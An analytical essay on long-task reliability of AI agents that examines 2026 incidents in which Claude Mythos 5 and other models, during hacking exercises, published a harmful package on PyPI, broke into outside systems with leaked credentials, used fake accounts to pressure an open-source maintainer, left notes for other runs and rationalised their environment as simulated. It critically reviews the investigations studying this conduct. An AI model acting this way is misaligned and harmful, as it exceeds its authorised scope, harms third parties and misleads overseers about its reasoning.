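Even a very reliable agent can be likely to make a serious mistake if it takes enough steps. Suppose each step has the same probability $p$ of a serious wrong turn, whatever happened before. The probability of at least one in $n$ steps is

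$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the agent gets through a single step safely 99.9% of the time, but the probability of at least one wrong turn is 63% over 1,000 steps and 95% over 3,000. To keep that probability to 5% over 3,000 steps, the agent would have to average no more than one wrong turn in about 58,000 steps. Nobody could establish a rate that low by watching a few runs.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this reasoning to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a person would need for it. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing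 a two-day task.

The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those where it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes, so the predicted length for 80% success is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and Ord concluded in 2026 that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data do not support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed,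 so the average risk among the remaining tasks is 2.2%, even though the risk within each task has not changed.

Repeating each task helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at tasks of a certain length. If each attempt is like a coin flip, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time.

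Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. So $p$ is not a fixed property of a model, and someone who measures it on short tasks may underestimate the risk in long ones.

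### Why the steps are not independent

The formula gives the chance of a first mistake, but what happens afterwards matters more for a shop. The assumption that steps are independent fails badly after a mistake, because the mistake stays in the context and influences later steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolated this effect with simple, repetitive tasks. A model made more errors when its history contained its own earlier errors. Showing it only the most recent turns improved its accuracy, while asking it to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same research found no such effect when models reasoned before answering, which may be part of why newer agents are steadier.

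If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the average error rate poorly predicts what will happen in a single run. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps. If the mistakes are independent, 63% of 1,000-step runs contain at least one, usually one or two. If they come in bursts of ten, only about 10% of runs contain any, but those runs have ten or more. The early Vending-Bench results look more like bursts, since some runs were profitable and others collapsed.

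The environment also responds to mistakes. In Vending-Bench, the software sent a standard reminder to continue the mission whenever the agent stopped using its tools. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business closed, it answered these reminders with increasingly extreme refusals. The $2 fee was an ordinary charge, but it looked like theft to an agent whose context included its own claim that the business no longer existed.

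Human customers respond more cleverly than a simulation does. When Claudius gave one employee a discount code, the next could cite it to ask for the same, so one concession made others more likely. Some customers were also trying to make Claudius fail. A tester who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, then tell colleagues what worked. Because such testers search for messages that cause mistakes, $p$ is no longer the chance that an ordinary message causes one. This may be why a shop that had become profitable among Anthropic's employees gave away its stock to journalists.

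### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Some of the shop's mistakes recurred and others seemed random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by giving a model the same task many times. Bias is the part of the error that remains when the answers are averaged, and variance is the part that comes from the answers differing among themselves:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

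They call the share of the error that is due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right price for a metal cube is $100, and three agents quote for it repeatedly:

| Quotes | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | $70 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| $70 or $130, equally often | $100 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| $60 or $100, equally often | $80 | 400 | 400 | 50% |

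The first two agents have the same total error but need different remedies. A rule that corrects for low quotes would fix the agent that always says $70. It would not help the one that alternates between $70 and $130, but averaging many of its quotes would.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. They adapted the formula to each kind of answer. On all the tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

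Longer reasoning might reflect harder questions, so they also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The errors in the longer half were more inconsistent, although accuracy was about the same. This does not prove that length causes inconsistency. On some questions, a long argument may be able to support more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

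Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected. An agent often cannot do this, because actions such as sending an email cannot be averaged.

The paper concludes that when future AI systems fail on complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted in February 2026, argues that the experiments do not support this conclusion. Error-incoherence measures how much of a model's error is random, not how large the error is. A model that is almost always right can therefore score close to 100% if its few errors are random, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero.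 The critique also objects that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that we can learn little from small models about far more capable systems.

These objections weaken the forecast but not the finding about length, which the critique largely accepts. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call that finding their most robust and describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

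In their reply to the critique, the researchers also agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, which is whether errors are consistent across separate attempts. They did not measure whether errors are consistent within a single attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five Vending-Bench runs differed greatly from one another, but within the run where it declared the business closed, it held to that claim for hundreds of messages, however often the software prompted it to continue.

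## Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet: explaining one run of 1,881 actions

An agent in the simulated shop stuck to a mistaken claim for hundreds of messages, but it harmed nobody. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a far more capable Anthropic model, kept writing that it was in a simulation while it acted on the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) describes how the company tried to find out why.

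The run was a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill in which the model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and spent most of the run trying to get it there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that check new software. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another. (Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the subject of Anthropic's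 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).)

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, six days after the company had found the run in a search of 141,006 transcripts. It stated that Claude believed the package registry was part of the simulation. On this account, the model was wrong about where it was but otherwise followed its instructions for the exercise. Anthropic judged that this incident and two similar ones were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. But it also said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour.

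The evidence for the belief was the model's chain of thought. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued that it was not on the real internet. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

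By August 31 Anthropic was less sure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provisionally diagnosed motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now described the reasoning as biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing.

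Under the two accounts, the model would respond differently to better evidence. If it was honestly mistaken, the evidence should have stopped it. If it was set on finishing the task and found reasons afterwards, the evidence might have changed what it wrote but left its actions much the same.

### Reading the reasoning

When the model saw signs of the real internet, it usually treated them as features of the simulation. After finding many real domain names, it described "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors. At action 81 it wrote that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next action it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

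To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise such signs at all, the researchers showed each tool result to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. In its reasoning, it treated 72% of the results as simulated and did not address the question for the other 27%. Anthropic describes the 1% as a share of all actions, but three is 1% of about 300, not of 1,881, so these percentages must refer to a smaller set.

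Part of the gap between 79% and 1% comes from the test itself. The copies had not read the prompt, which said that there was no internet access. Security exercises often imitate real services in detail, as Anthropic had pointed out in July, so even an unbiased reader who knew about the exercise would have called fewer of the results real. The copies also had to say whether each result was real, while the model in the run could ignore the question. This explains little of the gap, because even among the results it did judge, the model called fewer than one in fifty real. A fairer test would give each copy the original prompt and one result, but none of the model's earlier reasoning.

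The researchers also found five places where the model noticed a sign of realism and wrote that its next step would work either way. This may show that it did not care whether the internet was real. But it wrote none of these remarks while considering a harmful action, and saying that a technical step works in both cases can simply be a statement of fact. A better sign of indifference is that the model never tested the question systematically, even when its plan had led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of such an exercise.

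### Interrupting the run with a question

A chain of thought contains only what the model happened to write, so the researchers needed another way to get answers to their own questions. They cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a message from a human, and sampled the model's reply. In the main version, they asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70, up to 88% of the replies acknowledged that the internet might be real. The share stayed near 60% until about action 170, dropped to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the package went online around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model received more and more evidence that the internet was real, so its stated view moved against the evidence. The missing prompt cannot explain this change, because the model had been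 told the same thing about internet access at action 70 as at action 1,400.

The curve also changes suddenly at two points. Like Codex, the software around Mythos 5 shortens a long history when it no longer fits, a step Anthropic calls compaction. After the first compaction, at about action 870, the acknowledgements fell from between 5% and 25% to almost none. After the second, at about action 1,690, they jumped to 40% and then settled around 30%. The network stayed the same, and only the text in its context changed. So at least some of what looks like the model's belief depended on how that text described the run so far.

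The replies also depended on how the researchers asked. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a direct question about the internet. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of replies, up from 13%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it writes to humans. That is a natural reading, but an offer of secrecy may also suggest to the model that it has something to confess. In another comparison, the model admitted possible harm in 13% of replies right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to show much.

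Sometimes the model admitted a small chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the admission and declared that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first said there was a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

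Anthropic concludes that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had a settled belief to report. Each answer is sampled at random, and each question changes the context, so the model may have had no fixed view and produced whichever estimate suited the latest message. That would fit the diagnosis of biased reasoning, but it would then be impossible to say whether the model "really knew".

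### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests the model's behaviour without asking it questions. The researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real or more simulated, restarted the model, and counted how often it continued. They did this at action 58, when the model was only exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to settle on publishing the package. They sampled five turns each time, and another Claude model wrote the outside systems' replies.

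In about 11% of the unedited restarts at action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real. That share rose to 88% when the researchers added technical details typical of a real service, and fell to almost zero when they added signs of a simulation. Yet in all three conditions, the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of restarts. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of restarts, and again the evidence had no clear effect. In one restart, the model ended its assessment of the package registry with the words "proceeding regardless".

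The researchers also asked some of the restarted models whether their actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points combined, 10% said yes or maybe without edits, 17% with signs of a real internet and 3% with signs of a simulation. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and those for 10% and 17% overlap. All three figures are much lower than the 88%, so many restarts that allowed for a real target seem not to have said that real people or systems might be affected.

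The behaviour did change after one edit, in which a line in the results stated outright that the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never continued on its original route to publishing the package, and in 22% of the restarts it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. So its actions did depend on whether it thought the internet was real, but only when the text was explicit.

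This could mean that the model would stop only if it thought the target was likely enough to be real. "The target might be real" can express a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and the cues may have raised the model's estimate, but not enough to make it stop. But July's account fails on this reading too, because an agent that publishes harmful software while writing that the registry may well be real is taking a risk with other people's systems, which is what Anthropic means by recklessness.

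The restarts also have limits. Each one kept everything the model had done up to that point, so some of the misbehaviour may be a continuation of what was already in the transcript. A model that had faced the same evidence from its first action might have behaved differently. The simulated replies may also have differed from those of real systems.

### The momentum effect

The researchers suspected that the model kept going mainly because it had already been going. They tested this by inserting a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not interact with any others. They placed the reminder near the harmful actions, either as the last thing in the context or a few model turns earlier.

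| Position of the reminder | Restarts in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. The reminder lost more than a third of its effect after a single turn of the model's activity. The model still had the reminder in its context, but it also had a more recent record of its own continued activity. This resembles the earlier finding that a model makes more errors when its history contains its own errors.

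The figures do not predict how well a reminder would work in a new run. The researchers seem to have kept the original turns after the inserted reminder, so in the edited transcript the model reads the reminder and ignores it. This would rarely happen in a real run, because nine times out of ten the model would have stopped at once. The 40% therefore shows how strongly the model follows its own recent actions in an unlikely situation. Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they inserted sentences that a model would not have written itself.

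The test also changes two things at once. Three turns of activity put more text between the reminder and the next action, and they contain examples of the model disobeying. Replacing those turns with harmless text of the same length would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the earlier disobedience.

Momentum may help explain why the model read the evidence in a biased way. If the text so far makes the next step of the plan very likely, the reasoning before that step is likely to support it. At each point the model had already taken hundreds of actions that made sense only in a simulation, and concluding that the internet was real would have contradicted all of them. This remains a hypothesis, and Anthropic says only that it suspects momentum contributed.

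### Looking for unspoken doubt

The researchers used two interpretability tools to check whether the model's activations matched its words. Natural language autoencoders turn the activations into short paragraphs, and the template lens scores the activations against single words.

In 234 actions, the model wrote explicitly that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the paragraphs contained a signal that it was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, the paragraph described a real Stripe page as having loaded. The template lens gave raised scores to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

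Anthropic rightly calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. The lens shows a difference of 3.4 percentage points, and hedging words could score higher for many reasons. For the 44 actions, Anthropic gives no comparable rate for passages in which the model did not mention a simulation. The autoencoder also produces some false descriptions, and "real" is an ordinary word for a page that looks exactly like Stripe's, so a description containing it need not mean that the network represented the simulation claim as false.

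The tools were also used on the model's answers to the follow-up questions. For 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the tools produced descriptions of rationalising in at least three of five attempts, such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that such a description may only summarise the text, because in these answers the model was arguing that it could continue.

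Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, because the company had just withdrawn a conclusion based on the chain of thought. Experience helps researchers notice faults in this evidence, but it does not make the model's statements more faithful. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the material and could not check all the classifications by hand. Among the classified results, it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because classifier errors tend to affect both sides equally. By that standard, the experiments with edited evidence and the scope reminder are the strongest part of the assessment.

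### A model that stopped by itself

Another incident involved an unnamed research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it on the public internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether this internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into an outside organisation's system. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

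In July this looked like good news, because the research model was the newest of the three models Anthropic had examined and the only one that stopped without being told to. Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but it wanted more tests before concluding that.

When the researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the restarts. The good outcome in the original run had been luck. Of the other models restarted from the same point, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped most often, in about 14% of cases. Mythos 5 stopped in less than 1%, and the rest never did.

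A model with a low chance of stopping within ten actions could still have been likely to stop in the long run. If every block of ten actions gave it a 5.5% chance of stopping, whatever had happened before, the probability that it would have stopped would be 43% within 100 actions and 94% within 500. Under that assumption, the model would almost certainly have stopped eventually, but nobody could have said when, and it might have done a lot of damage first.

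The chances may instead be closely linked. Suppose a restarted model either takes the company's name seriously at once or explains it away, and that the explanation, once written, stays in the context and keeps the model from reconsidering. Then 5.5% of the restarts would stop early and the rest would never stop, even after 500 actions. Anthropic says it does not know which possibility is closer to the truth. I lean towards linked chances because of the momentum effect, since each action against the company adds to the record of carrying on.

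Longer restarts could help show whether the chances are independent or linked. If they are independent, about 5.5% of the restarts that continued through the first ten actions should stop during the next ten, and if they are linked, that rate should fall. But the rate would also fall if different restarts had different fixed chances of stopping, as in Zhao's example of easy and hard tasks. To tell these two explanations for a fall apart, researchers would have to restart the model several times from the end of each continuation.

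The researchers did establish that the 5.5% stopping rate depended on the company's name and on how the model's reasoning began. The model never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, or when they began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening it stopped 14% of the time, so putting words into the reasoning may itself have had some effect.

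The model read the evidence with a milder form of the bias seen in Mythos 5. While it was considering whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. A separate copy, shown the same observations one at a time, counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a chance result. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias, at least in part, in every answer. In 28% of the answers, it changed its conclusion and said that the internet was real.

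The model's stated intentions were less reliable. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it then continued with the task. It usually either argued that the target was simulated or narrowed what it planned to do. The autoencoder gave stable signs that the model was rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was only the remaining 15 answers, the same rate would produce less than one case on average, so finding none would be weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

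The effect was much clearer when the researchers changed the model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. When restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from the later point where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The attack seems to have happened partly because the model could neither complete the exercise nor leave it.

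### Different reasons for carrying on

The other incidents cast doubt on the idea that the claim about a simulation made the attacks possible. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It wrote that the website was real and that the data belonged to real users, and it attacked anyway. When asked about the target, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. It usually assumed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none.

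Resampling supported the idea that permission affected this model's behaviour more than whether the company was real. The model engaged with the real site in about 69% of unedited restarts, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. With a notice from the site that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of that engagement was reading pages and data. With a firmer message from the user, it fell to zero.

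In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, still found no way to end the session, and broke into an outside system. It never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it called the systems part of the exercise. It never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic has not studied this run as closely as the others.

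One model wrote that everything was fake, another that its target was real but part of the exercise, and a third that the systems belonged to the exercise, without calling them simulated. All three continued. This pattern fits the explanation that the drive to finish the task comes first and the model then justifies continuing with whatever the situation offers. But four incidents with different models and tasks cannot prove this, and all four prompts contained the same false statement about internet access.

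### Whether Mythos 5 would do it again

Restarts from a transcript show how likely the model was to continue, but not how likely it was to get into that position. To measure the latter, the researchers built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a harmful package or deceiving a person, in 82% of its runs, so the real run was not a fluke. The rate was 31% for the later model Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, also a later model.

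In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people and companies it met as bots or actors. It never caused severe harm while writing that the computers and the people and companies were all real. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

In these tests, though, the models were right that the environment was simulated. A realistic enough imitation would make a careful model behave as it would on the real internet, but the researchers could not be sure that theirs was good enough. For instance, a language model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and they may have read that way. The program that ran the tests also tried to provoke bad behaviour. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them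 would do harm in ordinary use.

### The search through training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause. It examined production models as far back as the Claude 4 series, along with transcripts from reinforcement learning.

If training had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. The researchers found mild forms of it in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes of five recent models. For Mythos 5 the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late, and it did not clearly rise for the other four. In the largest group of cases from Mythos 5, the model broke a rule because it thought the tests would not check for violations. Other cases involved guessing what was in the answer key or finding a loophole in the instructions. None of these episodes was nearly as severe as the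 PyPI run.

A rarer pattern looks more like the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was not real. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was "a sandbox anyway". Most of these episodes came from computer tasks in which faults made the intended solution unavailable. On some tasks of this kind, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% by the end. The early rate was far above the rates Anthropic measured for other models late in training.

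The model was right about those websites too. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This would explain why Mythos 5 was so ready to doubt that the internet was real, but not why it treated a simulation as permission to do harm. The falling rates don't suggest that training was encouraging this combination.

Further evidence comes from the training Anthropic left out. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting that. The other omitted these tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were slightly worse but within normal variation. Anthropic released that version and now calls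 the omission a mistake.

To test its effect, the researchers resumed training from a checkpoint partway through, using a wider set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the additional tasks about 2.8. This is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show what caused that reasoning, because training can reduce it without reversing the original cause.

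On the same scale, most of the older Claude models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, which is worse than Mythos 5. Yet in the simulated exercises, the older models tested took severely harmful actions in between 21% and 39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. A general tendency to biased reasoning therefore cannot by itself explain Mythos 5's higher rate. Mythos 5 may have been more persistent, or better at finding a way out of its environment, but the scores do not distinguish between these possibilities.

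In August Anthropic had suggested that faulty training tasks were at least partly responsible. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks, and its behaviour was more severe than that of the company's production models. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can produce reckless behaviour, but not that this happened to Mythos 5, whose training included efforts to find and remove such tasks.

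### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, whose task-length data Ord analysed, to investigate all four incidents independently. METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. By early December 2026, METR had published no findings from the investigation.

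METR did publish a different review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of Anthropic's general risk report from August. The reviewers used only that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The review is not an independent check on the explanation of the PyPI run.

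For now, that explanation comes from Anthropic, which trained the model and chose which experiments to run. Anthropic has released the transcript, so anyone can read what Mythos 5 did and wrote and dispute how the company classified it. Outsiders would need access to the same model to repeat the restarts, and to its activations to check the claims about unspoken doubt. Even with both, METR might not reach a single answer, because Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

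## The UK AI Security Institute incident: two investigations of the same behaviour

In July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The tests were a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, whereas in the PyPI run the model had reached the internet because of a configuration error. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do.

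AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

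In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, and the maintainer refused. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told a maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". The model kept trying until it ran out of tokens.

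In some runs, faulty instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. An exercise with no permitted solution probably makes a model more likely to try a forbidden one. But AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

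### Runs that left traces for one another

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, although nobody had set them up as a team. Resetting the test network between runs would not have prevented this, because the messages were on a public website.

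The 122 runs were therefore not 122 independent trials. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of acting outside its limits when it starts alone and a 30% chance when it finds another agent's notes. Once the notes exist, about six of the next 20 runs will include unsanctioned actions, instead of one. An evaluator who treats those runs as independent will conclude that the model does this 30% of the time, even though the rate for an agent starting alone is 5%. For the same reason, nine runs in 43, or 21%, may not be the rate at which Mythos 5 would misbehave by itself.

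The traces also complicate the explanation of any single run. A later agent's transcript can show that it found an account and decided to use it, but the reason the account existed is in another agent's transcript. Investigators could restart the later run with the notes removed, to see how much they mattered, and restart the earlier run to see how often it leaves notes at all. If it does so in 10% of restarts, the later agent's chance of misbehaving, calculated before either run begins, is

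$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%$$

After the notes appear, the chance is 30%. Both figures are correct. The earlier figure is useful for predicting how a new series of tests will go, and the 30% figure is useful for explaining what happened in a run where the notes were already there.

An agent can also leave misleading notes for itself. When the software compacted the history of the worst run, the summary described real people as "personas" and part of the setting as simulated. From then on, the model read its earlier guess as part of the record.

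### Two reports on the same day

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on October 23, 2026, and both focus on the worst run. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a compaction summary made just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary, let the model run for up to 50 turns, and counted how often it continued the attack. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions using information from the original transcripts, so nothing reached the internet.

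The 16 possible edits included statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers restarted the run 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. In every restart, they also replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. The attack therefore did not depend on those labels, but the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the original run.

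Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 restarts that had all 16 edits. With so few restarts, the true rate of continuing could be as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. "Continued" includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one.

The researchers then added a section to the summary whose heading included "DO NOT ATTACK". With this section, Mythos 5 continued the attack in only three of 25 restarts. The other edits already described the maintainer as a real person outside the exercise, so the new section mainly added an order. That order stopped most of the attacks, although sixteen facts had made no visible difference to the model's actions. A reminder of the permitted targets had a similar effect in the PyPI restarts.

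One possible reason is that the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. The facts gave the model grounds to abandon that plan, while the instruction directly contradicted it. Deleting the list and keeping the facts would test this.

Anthropic examined the same transcript in depth, along with the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions. It called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", as quoted by Constantin. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated it about as serious as the PyPI run, although the model had departed somewhat less from its task because it tried the permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum also reports evidence that recognising the harm early made the model less likely to attack, but that it almost never stopped an attack once it had begun.

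That difference matters when interpreting AISI's restarts, because they begin after the model has already acted against the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues built a separate set of scenarios to find out how often models start such an attack.

| | Järviniemi and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The worst run, and 100 new scenarios | The worst run, and eight other runs |
| After information that the targets were real | Mythos 5 kept attacking | Mythos 5 kept attacking |
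| Newer Claude models | Attacked far less often | Began the attack far less often |
| Reason for the improvement | Could be evaluation awareness | Better training may have contributed |

The agreement between the two investigations is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been fully separate. The two groups worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings, although AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent. AISI also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to simulate the environment and classify the results. METR is to carry out a third review.

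### What the model said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model direct questions about the maintainer at the points where they restarted it. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its actions did not change. Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Of the seven models in this comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

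The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the other models. A question about harm to a real person may itself suggest the answer.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harm carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. A simpler possibility is that the models often did not consider harm during the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the restarts in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered the answer it would have given if someone had asked about harm.

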